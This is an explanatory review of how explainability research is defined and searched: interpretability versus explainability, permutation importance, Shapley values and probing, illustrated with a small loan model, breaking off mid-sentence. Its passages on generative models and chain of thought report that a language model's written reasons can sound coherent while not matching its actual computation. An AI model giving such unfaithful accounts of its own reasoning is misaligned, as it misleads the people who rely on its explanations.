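# What counts as explainability research in machine learning: interpretability, feature attribution, counterfactuals, probing and representation engineering compared

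## What there is to explain in a model, and why a review needs a boundary

Explainability research tries to make the behaviour of machine learning models understandable to people. A model can be accurate even though nobody, including its developers, can say why it gave a particular answer. Researchers have worked on this problem since the 1990s under names such as explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), interpretable machine learning and intelligibility. They have never agreed on the terms. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, found that some authors still distinguish interpretability from explainability, while others use the two words interchangeably.

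Loose vocabulary matters little until someone tries to count or summarise the literature. They then have to decide which papers belong, and the decision changes the result. For example, one paper might train a small classifier on a language model's internal numbers to test whether they hold grammatical information (probing), while another might add a vector to those numbers to make the model's answers more polite (steering). A survey of explainability research could include or exclude either. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) counted 617 explainability papers at three large machine-learning conferences. About 31% dealt with concepts that models represent internally, 19% with mechanistic interpretability (the reverse-engineering of a network's computations) and 18% with feature attribution (measuring how much each input contributed to an output), and some papers fell into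 more than one category. A reviewer who defined explainability as the study of which inputs drove which outputs would exclude many of these papers, and attribution would make up a much larger share of those that remained.

### A model small enough to check by hand

In this report, a model is a function that takes numbers describing a case and returns a number or a category. Each measured property, such as an income, a pixel or a word, is an input feature. A neural network computes its answer in stages called layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up, usually applies a simple non-linear operation, and passes the results on. Researchers call these results activations, and the activations of one layer, written in order, form a vector. Layers between the input and the output are hidden layers, and the individual positions in them are hidden units.

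Consider a lender whose model has three input features: income x1, debt x2, and a postcode flag x3 that equals 1 for applicants from certain districts and 0 for everyone else. Income and debt are in the same unit, say tens of thousands of euros. The model has one hidden layer with two units, followed by a score:

- h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
- h2 = x3
- s = 1·h1 + 0·h2

The lender approves the loan if s is at least 2. The unit h1 holds income minus debt, or zero if debt is larger, and h2 copies the postcode flag. The 1 and the 0 in the last line are weights, which training would set in a real network.

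An applicant has income 3, debt 2 and a postcode flag of 1, written (3, 2, 1). This input produces the activations h1 = 1 and h2 = 1. The score is 1, and the lender refuses the loan.

The postcode reaches the hidden layer intact, but the zero in the score means that nothing uses it. Networks trained on real data can also carry information that has no bearing on a given output, but nobody can spot it by reading a formula. According to Molnar's textbook chapter *Methods Overview*, a single prediction may involve millions of multiplications, and no person can follow them from input to output. Real networks also don't usually keep one property per unit, so researchers look for patterns or directions in the activation vector that correspond to a property, such as "the text is in French". Such a pattern is an internal feature.

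The literature mostly uses "feature" for both inputs and internal properties, which makes it harder to search. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, note that in traditional machine learning the word refers to an attribute of the input data, while researchers who study network internals use it for properties encoded in the neurons. Their example is a curve detector, a part of an image model that responds when a picture contains a curve. The model learns to detect curves without being given them as a separate input. In the loan model, the postcode is both the input feature x3 and an internal feature along the h2 direction.

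### By design or post hoc, local or global, faithful or plausible

People can understand the lender's rule without a special technique because the formulas are short enough to read. A model that people can follow directly is interpretable by design. Short decision trees and linear models with few terms are the usual examples. *Methods Overview* would call only the simplest models entirely interpretable, but allows that people can still read single coefficients of a large regression or single rules in a long list. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training. Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer models that are interpretable by design where feasible, but point out that nobody knows how to build a large language model that way, so post-hoc methods are often the only tools available.

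Interpretability by design and post-hoc explanation can overlap. Linear regression is a textbook case of interpretability by design. But if you multiply each coefficient by the applicant's value for that feature, then subtract the average of that product over the data, you get Shapley values, which most people classify as post-hoc attribution. A reviewer who wants only post-hoc work will have to decide whether to include calculations like this one.

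A local explanation accounts for a single prediction, such as this refusal, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves over a whole population of inputs. In the loan model, a little more income raises the score of the applicant above, but it does nothing for someone with income 1 and debt 4, because h1 stays at zero until income exceeds debt. A global explanation can therefore correctly include income as a factor even though a small change in income would not affect this second person's score.

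The third distinction is between faithful and plausible explanations. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes, and plausible if people find it believable. Suppose the lender's staff tell the applicant that the postcode caused the refusal. Many people would believe this, given the history of lending by district, but the correct explanation is that the applicant's income did not exceed their debt by enough. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, warn that an unfaithful explanation method makes it hard to uncover bias in a model. The loan example shows that a false explanation can also suggest discrimination that did not occur. Generative models make the problem worse because they produce fluent explanations of their own answers, and Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that these can sound coherent without reflecting what the model did.

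Faithfulness is harder to check than to define. Researchers have tested it by randomising a model's weights to see whether the explanation changes, by altering the inputs that the explanation marks as important, and by retraining the model without those inputs. These tests measure different things, and Moshkovitz and colleagues observe that one method can pass some and fail others, so two papers may disagree about whether it is faithful. A faithful explanation can also have too little detail to be useful. "The decision depended on income and debt" is true of the refusal but tells the applicant almost nothing. The glossary in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) uses a separate term, completeness, for whether an explanation gives enough detail about the variables and values the model used.

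Whether an explanation is complete depends on what one wants explained. The rule "approve if income minus debt is at least 2" gives the same decision as the loan model for every possible applicant, so it fully accounts for the lender's decisions, but it omits half of the network's hidden layer. Much of the disagreement over what belongs in explainability research is about whether omissions like this matter.

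### Different questions about one refusal

The table sets out five questions that someone might ask about the lender's model, with the term that usually goes with each.

| Question | Usual term | What the investigator works with |
|---|---|---|
| How much did income, debt and postcode each contribute to this applicant's score? | Feature attribution | Inputs and outputs; for some methods also the model's gradients |
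| Which input features does the model rely on across all applicants? | Feature importance | A dataset of applicants and the model's outputs |
| What change to the application would have led to approval? | Counterfactual explanation | Inputs and outputs |
| What can one recover about the applicant from h1 and h2 alone? | Probing | Activations |
| What happens to the decision if someone alters h1 or h2? | Representation engineering | Activations, and the means to change them |

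Some authors treat importance and attribution as one thing, but the questions behind them are distinct. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) separate the methods along similar lines in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. In their account, input attribution identifies which inputs matter, while an ordinary probe identifies only what is decodable, meaning what a separate classifier can recover from the activations. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to intervene by deliberately changing the activations and watching the output. Steering is one such intervention, in which researchers add a vector, called a steering vector, to the activations. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) make the same reservation about probes in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*. They note that a probe can establish that information is present at some depth of a network, but not what the network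 does with it.

The postcode flag shows why the reservation matters. A researcher who probes the loan model will correctly report that its hidden layer contains the applicant's postcode, while one who runs an attribution method should report that the postcode contributed nothing to the score. A reader who took both papers as evidence about whether the model uses postcodes would think they contradicted each other.

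People also need different things from an explanation of the model. A refused applicant mostly wants to know what would have led to approval. An auditor who suspects discrimination by district may care that the hidden layer encodes the postcode, even if the output doesn't currently depend on it, because retraining could change that. A survey that covers counterfactual explanations but not probing will therefore serve the applicant much better than the auditor.

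### How a systematic review works

A systematic review surveys literature by a stated procedure, so that other people can check or repeat it. Reviewers begin with a search string, the exact combination of words they enter into a database. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) includes its full search string. The string matches titles and abstracts that contain a word beginning with "explainab", "interpretab", "understandab" or "transparen" within one word of "AI", "machine learning" or an equivalent, or that contain "XAI" alone. Small choices in the wording greatly affect which papers the search finds. An abstract that contains "interpretable neural networks" but none of the listed combinations would not match. Most papers on probing would also be missed, unless they happened to include one of the listed phrases.

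The reviewers then screen the papers. They remove duplicates, discard papers whose titles and abstracts are clearly off the subject, and read the rest in full. At both reading stages they apply an inclusion rule, the written test a paper must pass to count. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective* (2022) required an empirical study. It started from 1,707 articles, dropped 1,190 on title and abstract, read 517 in full and kept 58. Sawant and Krejčí's rule admits steering vectors and excludes methods that only perturb a model's inputs from outside. Other rules depend on how a paper describes itself. Moshkovitz and colleagues filtered abstracts by keyword and then had a language model judge whether each paper claimed to be primarily about explainability. They reasoned that without agreed definitions, a paper's own claim is the only test available. Jacovi (2023), in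 *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, took the opposite view in principle and counted work on explaining AI systems even where its authors never call it that.

Reviewers judge a search by its precision, the share of retrieved papers that are relevant, and its recall, the share of relevant papers that it retrieved. Precision is easier to estimate, because one can read a sample of the results. Jacovi read 100 papers from a keyword search and found 99% of them relevant. Estimating recall requires knowing about papers that the search missed. When Jacovi added papers from hand-made reading lists and from citations, the collection grew from 3,101 papers to 5,199, so the keyword search had found at most about 60% of the relevant literature. The search terms included "feature attribution", "saliency" and "counterfactual explanation", but none for probing or steering.

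A literature search misses the most work in areas where researchers don't use the search term. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka called this problem "exclusion" when they searched for papers on mechanistic interpretability. They also had the opposite problem, "broadness", which filled their results from the medical database PubMed with papers on mechanisms in biology. Their search for the phrase in the Web of Science database, run on one day in April 2025, returned 24 papers. *Mechanist* (2026) draws on a collection of about 13,000 papers and research blogs on the same subject. A further year of publishing, a different database and the inclusion of blogs explain part of that gap. Much of the rest presumably reflects differences in what each team counted as mechanistic interpretability.

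Keyword searches may also miss older work. Nauta and colleagues, in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), found only five papers from 2014 and three from 2015, and suggested that the topic may have been less popular then or that researchers were not yet using the terms. An alternative is to collect every paper from a fixed set of venues and sort them afterwards. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, did this with 80,814 papers from five conferences because they expected a database search on AI terms to bring in too much peripheral material. This method excludes anything published elsewhere, including the blogs where much early work on network internals appeared.

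Precision and recall both depend on which papers count as relevant, and only the inclusion rule determines that. Suppose 200 papers count as explainability research under some rule, and a search string retrieves 300 papers, including 150 of those 200. Precision is 50% and recall is 75%. If the reviewer then decides that probing counts too, and this adds 100 relevant papers that the string did not retrieve, precision stays at 50% but recall falls to 150 out of 300, or 50%, even though the search string is the same.

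## Explainability and interpretability: one notion or two

Suh and colleagues' search string matches abstracts that mention either "explainable AI" or "interpretable AI". Many authors use the two words as synonyms, others treat one as a branch of the other, and some use them as opposites. *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) reproduces what 13 earlier works say about the two words. Some definitions conflict so directly that the same model is interpretable but not explainable under one, and the reverse under another.

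### One meaning for both words

Tim Miller writes, "I equate 'interpretability' with 'explainability'," in an extract that Zschech and colleagues reproduce. He defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. By this definition, the loan refusal is easy to interpret and just as easy to explain, since anyone can see from the formulas that income exceeded debt by 1 when the lender required 2. Miller distinguishes both terms from "explanation", which is one way for people to reach an understanding. Another is to build a model whose decisions are easier to understand.

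Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim offer another popular definition of interpretability: "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". Because this defines interpretability partly as the ability to explain, it doesn't help readers distinguish interpretability from explainability.

Some authors distinguish interpretability from explainability but do not maintain the distinction. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describe an interpretable model as one people can understand from its structure, and explainability as a model's ability to explicitly describe what informs its decisions. They then say they will use the words interchangeably, "as is commonly practiced in the literature".

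### A property of the design, or the name of the whole field

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is the best-known defender of a strict separation. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) contrasts models that are interpretable from the start with attempts to explain black boxes afterwards. In the definition that Zschech and colleagues quote, the designers of an interpretable model limit its form, either to make it useful to someone or to keep it consistent with what is known about the domain. The lender could, for example, require that extra income never lower a score. In explainable machine learning, researchers build a second model to explain a black box. Rudin's black boxes include proprietary functions as well as ones too complicated to understand, so a simple scoring formula would count as one if the lender kept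 it secret.

Moshkovitz and colleagues use the words in nearly the same way. They reserve "explainable AI" for post-hoc methods and call a model interpretable if its designers specified its decision logic explicitly and kept that logic to "human-scale complexity".

Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, draw a similar contrast but make explainability the broader concept. They treat interpretability as a passive property that comes from a model's design, the degree to which the model makes sense to a human observer. Explainability is active and covers anything a model does to clarify its internal functions, so a model that is not interpretable can still become explainable. The survey isn't entirely consistent, because its glossary also defines interpretability as "the ability to explain or to provide the meaning in understandable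 terms", which sounds active.

Other researchers nest the terms the opposite way. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) call interpretability "the study of explaining models in understandable terms to humans" and divide it into an intrinsic and a post-hoc paradigm. They therefore count post-hoc attribution as interpretability research, whereas Rudin would say that people use it when they lack an interpretable model. Himabindu Lakkaraju co-wrote both this paper and the one by Moshkovitz and colleagues, so even one researcher's publications need not follow one convention.

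Zhong distinguishes the two terms by what they apply to. Explainability applies to a result, and is "the capacity to construct an account of a model output" for a particular question and audience. Interpretability can apply to data, a model or an explanation, and is the degree to which someone can understand it. The lender's data are interpretable to a reader who knows that x3 marks certain districts. The model is interpretable to someone who can follow the formulas, and the refusal letter is interpretable if the applicant understands it. Whether staff can follow the model does not determine whether their letter is clear. Zhong adds that none of these capacities guarantees that the account is faithful.

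Authors also disagree about whether interpretability is a property of the model. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call it a characteristic of the model. Nicholas Berente and colleagues, whom Zschech and colleagues also quote, write that interpretability "highlights the interpreter, not the algorithm", so a model can be interpretable to one person but not to another. They treat explainability as the property of the algorithm.

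### Meaning against mechanism

Broniatowski (2021) distinguishes the two terms differently in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report that bases its definitions on experimental psychology. An interpretation is an account of what an output means for people, given their goals and the system's purpose. An explanation accurately describes the mechanism that produced the output, often so that engineers can improve it. In Broniatowski's example, a car's "check engine" light comes on. The explanation might be that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow, while the interpretation for the driver is that the car needs to go to a mechanic.

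In the loan case, an explanation in this sense would be that h1 was 1, the postcode had a weight of zero, and the score was below 2. An interpretation would be that the applicant has too little income left after debt for the lender to take the risk. Broniatowski expects the explanation to suit technical staff, who can use it for debugging. He says an interpretable system should give no more detail than a person needs to make the decision.

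Physicists have used almost the reverse of Broniatowski's definitions. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) say that interpretability concerns a model's structure and explainability concerns its scientific content. On these definitions, someone interprets the loan model by reading off that h1 is income minus debt, with a floor at zero, and explains it by recognising h1 as the margin left after debt, a quantity that credit analysts already know. Broniatowski instead uses "explanation" for describing a model's mechanism and "interpretation" for connecting the model to what people already know and care about.

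### Whether an explainable model must be interpretable

The definitions also lead to different answers about whether one property entails the other. Haji Mohammadkhani, Bommi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering*, state that "an explainable model is always interpretable" but that the reverse does not hold. They connect interpretability with cause and effect between inputs and outputs, and explainability with the logic inside the model. (For their own review they then ignored the difference, so as not to lose papers.)

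| Source | Interpretability concerns | Explainability concerns | Can a model be explainable but not interpretable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudin | A form that people can use or that respects domain knowledge | A second model that accounts for a black box | Yes, this is the usual case |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | How far the model makes sense as designed | Actions that clarify how the model works | Yes |
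| Broniatowski | What an output means to its user | The mechanism behind the output | Yes, if the mechanism means nothing to the user |
| Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues | The relation between inputs and outputs | The model's internal logic | No |
| Gambhir and colleagues | The model's structure | The link between that structure and domain knowledge | No, although a partial interpretation is enough |

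With a reliable attribution method, people can know how much each input feature contributed to a large neural network's output without being able to follow the computation. Such a network is explainable but not interpretable under Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' definitions, and interpretable but not explainable under those of Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues, although both groups would agree on every fact about it.

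Other disagreements are smaller than they look. Gambhir and colleagues say that explainable but uninterpretable models "do not exist", because people must identify some component or behaviour of a model before they can relate it to domain knowledge. But they require little for a model to count as interpretable. They count a particle-physics prediction that requires a series of nearly impossible integrals as explainable, because physicists can identify some of its behaviour, such as how it scales. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues could accept this and still call the model uninterpretable.

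### What people mean in practice

For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) asked people who work with language software what they understood by "explainability" and "interpretability". They contacted 94 experts and interviewed 15, from companies and universities, between December 2023 and September 2024. Seven of the 15 said that the terms were interchangeable. Ten said that explainability is about accounting for a model's output, regardless of its internals, and ten said that interpretability is about understanding the model itself, including its internals.

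Only eight interviewees rejected interchangeable use, so at least two of the ten who tied explainability to outputs must have considered the words interchangeable despite associating them with different things. The interviewees most often tied interpretability to the mechanism, which contradicts Broniatowski's distinction. The sample is too small to say how common each view is, and the researchers warn against generalising from their percentages. Within the sample, the academics' definitions varied more than the industry practitioners'.

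Published papers are often no clearer. Narayanan, Schoeberl and Rudner (2025), in *Putting Explainable AI to the Test*, reviewed research on recommendation systems, the software that suggests films or products, for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They found that researchers described explainability and interpretability in varying ways and did not clearly differentiate them. CSET sorted the descriptions into four categories:

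- descriptions that rely on other principles
- descriptions of a system's technical implementation
- statements that the purpose is to give a rationale for recommendations
- descriptions of the outcomes that explainable or interpretable systems should bring about

Only the technical implementation category covers how a system is built. A paper in either of the last two categories could call almost any method explainable if it served the stated purpose. CSET cautions that the results may not carry over to other research areas, but a lack of definitions is not unique to recommendation systems. Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed 617 conference papers and found that only 11% formally defined any explainability objective.

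Authors who discuss terminology tend to distinguish "explainability" from "interpretability". *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* (Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues, 2022) lists six works that equate them and eight that distinguish them. Papers on terminology are a biased sample, however, because someone who sees no difference has little reason to write about it.

The confusion may also run mostly in one direction. Leblanc (2023) remarks in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* that authors often write "interpretability" where Leblanc would write "explainability", but not the reverse. If that is right, searching only for "explainability" will miss many papers on post-hoc methods, and searching only for "interpretability" will return many papers about models not designed to be interpretable.

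### What the law asks for

Legislators have mostly written about explanations and reasons without defining explainability. Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to disclose the principal reasons. The lender must also "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", in the wording Broniatowski quotes. This makes faithfulness a legal requirement, so a refusal letter that cited the applicant's postcode would break the rule if the postcode had not been a factor.

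European data-protection law is less specific. Recital 71 of the General Data Protection Regulation, part of the preamble that guides how courts read the binding articles, mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". It doesn't specify whether the explanation should cover the mechanism behind the decision or what the decision means for the person. Graziani and colleagues found a similar gap over the word "transparent". EU legislation uses it for giving people meaningful information about a system's underlying logic, while developers usually mean that they can take the system apart and follow its mechanics. Graziani and colleagues compare this to a car, where an engineer would think of pistons and a legislator of what the driver needs to know to start, stop and steer. Companies have to work with this ambiguity, and Dhaini and colleagues report that industry experts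 found it hard to identify what the EU's AI Act requires of them.

### Whether there is a single property to define

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that searching for one correct definition is a mistake because "interpretability" covers several different ideas. Papers give varied and sometimes non-overlapping reasons for wanting interpretable models, and they call models interpretable because of very different attributes. Lipton sorts these attributes into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanations, which concern what else people can learn from it.

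Transparency comes in several forms. A model is simulatable if a person can keep all of it in mind and work out its output for a given input. It is decomposable if its individual parts, such as its weights, make sense. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure rather than the finished model. The loan model is simulatable and decomposable. A linear model with 5,000 well-labelled input features is decomposable, since each coefficient has a meaning, but too large to be simulatable. Whether it is more interpretable than a small neural network depends on which form of transparency matters. Lipton therefore questions the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not.

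Lipton's terminology has caused confusion. Graziani and colleagues cite his paper once as an example of using "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, and once among those that clearly distinguish the two. Both readings are understandable, because Lipton treats post-hoc explanation as a part of interpretability rather than a separate notion.

One could reply that interpretability is a single property with many ingredients. Leblanc defines it as the degree to which a given person can understand a model's decision process from the model alone. On this definition, having few parameters, or rules that always push the score in one direction, can make a model more interpretable, but these are not separate kinds of interpretability. The definition is workable, but it covers only one of the ideas on Lipton's list and leaves out everything Lipton calls post-hoc interpretability. Leblanc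 also concedes that two people can reach different verdicts on the same model.

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that the notion deserves so much attention. Krishnan argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying decisions or preventing discrimination, and that they can often achieve these aims in other ways. For example, an auditor who suspects the lender of discriminating by district could switch the postcode flag for every applicant and check whether any score changes. The auditor would find that none does, without having to examine the model's weights.

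Leblanc points out that seeing exactly how a model weights its input features does not certify that it is fair, because harmless-looking features can carry information about a sensitive one. If incomes differ sharply between districts, for example, the lender's model could refuse most applicants from some of them while giving the postcode no weight. Researchers therefore mostly have to demonstrate fairness statistically.

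Krishnan's argument is weaker when people want the reasons themselves. Statistical tests over all applicants do not show why a particular applicant was refused, which Regulation B requires lenders to explain. Tests also cover only what someone thought to check. An auditor who had never suspected the postcode would not have switched it, but would have noticed it if they could read the model.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

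Rudin's position concerns practice as well as terminology. She argues that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail, credit or medical treatment, and use interpretable models instead. Critics have accepted some of her premises and rejected others.

The argument begins with a dilemma about faithfulness. In a passage that Leblanc quotes, Rudin reasons that an explanation that matched the black box completely would equal the original model, so nobody would need the original. If the explanation does not match completely, it is wrong in some cases. The rule "approve if income minus debt is at least 2" fits the loan model perfectly, so Rudin would tell the lender to discard the network and keep the rule.

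The dilemma depends on Rudin's definition of an explanation as a separate model that should replicate most of the black box's behaviour. Many explanations attempt much less. An explanation such as "With an income of 4 instead of 3, you would have been approved" can be exact for the refused applicant without making the model redundant, because a lender could not use it to decide other applications.

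*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) objects to the emphasis on faithfulness. It argues that critics often judge post-hoc methods solely by how well they reproduce the function a model has learned, whereas scientists use them to learn about nature. It draws a parallel with human experts, who perform reliably and rationalise their judgements afterwards, and it requires empirical checks on researchers' conclusions. This is a good reply for a biologist who can test a hypothesis in the laboratory, but it does little for a refused applicant, who needs to know what this particular model did.

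Another premise is that even accurate explanations may give too little information. Rudin and colleagues compare saliency maps, which highlight the pixels an image model used, to an estate agent who says that a price depends on the roof and the backyard but not how. Leblanc describes researchers who trained one model on images of handwritten digits with the correct labels and another on the same images with random labels. The saliency maps were similar, although the second model had learned nothing about digits. Researchers have also found systematic disagreement between post-hoc methods applied to the same cases and the same black box, according to Swamy, Frej and Käser (2025) in *Viewpoint*.

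These are serious faults in particular methods, but they don't show that every post-hoc method must fail. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) agrees with Rudin that post-hoc methods rely on approximations instead of a model's own computation, but says that interventions on internal components partly make up for this. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) states the objection more carefully. It says post-hoc methods can succeed in principle but aren't guaranteed to, because standard training rewards good predictions, not internal variables that people can use. It adds that even a faithful explanation can be arbitrary if many models fit the data equally well. This problem seems to affect Rudin's preferred models too, since two equally accurate decision trees can give an applicant different reasons.

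Rudin's recommendation also assumes that interpretable models can be accurate enough, since otherwise following it would lead to deaths and financial losses. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) argues that for high-stakes decisions "it is unclear that it is ever actually necessary" to use a black box, and that most people never try to build an interpretable alternative. Mumuni and Mumuni take the more common view that more interpretable models tend to be less accurate, but they limit this to complex problems and accept that simple models are competitive on simpler ones. Some of the experts Dhaini and colleagues interviewed reported that performance dropped with models that are explainable by design. Leblanc notes that interpretable models can also be harder to train, because requiring simplicity makes training a difficult optimisation problem.

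So this premise may hold for credit scoring but not for translation. Language models were long the obvious exception, and Moshkovitz and colleagues still treat them as one. The two 2026 papers on language models with built-in interpretability are attempts to remove that exception.

Leblanc disagrees most with the last step, from "interpretable models are possible" to "explanations are unnecessary". A person who can read a model still may not know which training examples shaped it, how its input features interact, or what change would reverse a decision. Leblanc illustrates this with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that look completely different when plotted but yield almost the same regression line. Someone who saw only the line could not tell which dataset it came from. Leblanc therefore recommends applying explanation methods to interpretable models, where people can check the explanation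 against the model. This follows Rudin's advice about which models to build but does not treat interpretability and explainability as opposites.

### A huge tree, opaque inputs and written reasoning

A decision tree with 10,000 nodes is interpretable by design if interpretability depends only on the type of model, since every rule is visible. It fails Moshkovitz and colleagues' requirement of human-scale complexity, and it is a black box in Rudin's sense if no human can comprehend it as a whole. But a single prediction follows only one path, which has about 12 tests if the tree is balanced and each test has two outcomes. An applicant could read that path in a minute. The tree is therefore fairly interpretable under Miller's definition, which concerns how well a person can understand the cause of a decision. The conflict disappears if we distinguish local from global understanding, because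 the tree is easy to understand one prediction at a time but hard to understand as a whole.

**A linear model on unintelligible inputs** has the opposite problem. Suppose the lender buys two undocumented scores, z1 and z2, from a data broker and computes s = 2·z1 − z2. Anyone can do the arithmetic, but nobody at the lender knows what the scores measure. Under Gambhir and colleagues' definitions, the model is interpretable, because its structure is clear, but not explainable, because no one can connect it to knowledge about credit. Under Broniatowski's, it is explainable, because one can describe the mechanism exactly, but not interpretable, because the output has no meaning in context. Zhong avoids this contradiction by calling the model interpretable but not its data. Mumuni and Mumuni make the same point about images, where people learn almost nothing from the coefficient for one pixel.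 They add that even with familiar inputs, coefficients become misleading when the features are strongly correlated.

**A language model's written reasoning** is a test case for whether an explanation has to be true. Many language models produce a chain of thought, a text that sets out steps towards an answer, but this text may not be faithful to the computation behind the answer. Moshkovitz and colleagues list chain-of-thought explanations among post-hoc techniques. This classification is awkward because the model itself writes the text, often before it gives the answer, and no separate method is involved. Chain of thought fits better under Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' definition of explainability as something a model does to clarify its workings. However, they also describe an explanation as an accurate proxy for the decision maker, so an unfaithful text would not qualify.

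Two NIST reports from 2021, both with Broniatowski as an author, define explanation differently. In the report he wrote alone, an explanation is an accurate description of the mechanism, so an unfaithful chain of thought does not qualify. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) defines an explanation as the evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process, whether or not it is correct, informative or intelligible, and treats accuracy as a separate principle that an explanation may fail. A reviewer using this definition would include any paper in which a model gives written reasons for its answers, while one using Broniatowski's would also require evidence that the reasons match what the model computed.

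## Feature importance and feature attribution

Feature importance and feature attribution both give every input feature a number, but importance usually describes a whole population, while attribution usually describes a single prediction. A lender might report that income is the most important input to its model overall, and that income added 2 points to one applicant's score.

Authors often swap the terms. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) calls the scores that explain single predictions "feature importance values", while *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) uses "attribution" for global importance. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes the two, defining attribution as the narrow problem of splitting a single prediction into contributions from its inputs and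 treating importance over a population as a separate, global measure. A reviewer who sorts papers by title alone will therefore put some of them in the wrong group.

### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model performs when someone scrambles one of its inputs. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on cases with known outcomes and record its error.
2. Shuffle the values of one input feature among the cases, leaving the other inputs alone.
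3. Run the model again and record the new error.
4. Repeat the shuffle several times and average the new errors.

The importance of input j is then:

importance(j) = average error with column j shuffled − error on the original data

Suppose the lender tests its model on four past applicants, each with a debt of 2. Their incomes were 1, 3, 4 and 6, so their scores are 0, 1, 2 and 4, and the model approves the last two. Suppose also that only these two could repay, so the model makes no errors. After the incomes are shuffled, each applicant is equally likely to have any of the four, two of which lead to approval. The model is then wrong half the time on average, so the importance of income is 0.5. Shuffling the postcode changes none of the model's decisions, so its importance is 0. The importance of debt is also 0, because everyone has the same debt and shuffling leaves the column unchanged.

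The two zeros have different causes. The model gives the postcode no weight, so the postcode's importance would be zero in any population. But the model subtracts debt from income, so in a population with varied debts, shuffling the debts could change many decisions. Permutation importance therefore depends on the population as well as the model.

When inputs are correlated, shuffling can also create implausible cases, such as a tiny income with a huge mortgage. The training data may contain nothing similar, so the model's errors on these cases can be a poor guide to how it behaves on real applicants. Other measures avoid shuffling, including some computed from counterfactual explanations.

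### Shapley values, integrated gradients and LIME

Attributing a score to its inputs requires a reference input for comparison, called the baseline. For the loan model, we use the baseline (0, 0, 0), meaning no income, no debt and a postcode flag of 0. The baseline has a score of 0, and the refused applicant (3, 2, 1) has a score of 1. Attribution divides this difference of 1 among income, debt and postcode.

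Researchers have proposed rules, or axioms, that a fair division should follow. Two of them matter most here:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the model's output for the applicant minus its output for the baseline.
- Null input: an input feature that never affects the output gets an attribution of zero.

Completeness in this sense concerns only the arithmetic, not whether an explanation gives enough detail.

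**Shapley values** come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its players. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee used them to unify several attribution methods under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). The procedure starts at the baseline and switches the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time, noting how much each switch changes the score. It then averages these changes over every possible order. As a formula:

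φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out input i. The term v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the other inputs have the baseline values. The first bracket is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

If income comes before debt, income raises the score from 0 to 3, and debt then lowers it to 1. If debt comes first, it has no effect, because the score cannot fall below zero, and income then raises the score from 0 to 1. Income comes before debt in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is the average of 3 and 1, which is 2. The value for debt is the average of −2 and 0, which is −1. The postcode gets 0. The result is (2, −1, 0), which adds up to 1.

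Shapley proved that only one division satisfies the axioms of completeness, null input, symmetry and linearity. Symmetry requires equal amounts for interchangeable inputs. Linearity requires that if a score is the sum of two parts, its attributions are the sums of the attributions for those parts. Calculating these Shapley values exactly takes a lot of computation because d inputs have 2^d possible sets. According to Sarpong and Commey, it is generally infeasible for more than 20 inputs, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of sets. For models made of decision trees, a faster algorithm can compute them exactly.

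**Integrated gradients**, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in 2017, changes all the inputs together. It moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the applicant x and tracks the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to a small change in each input. The attribution is the average gradient along the line, multiplied by the distance the input has moved:

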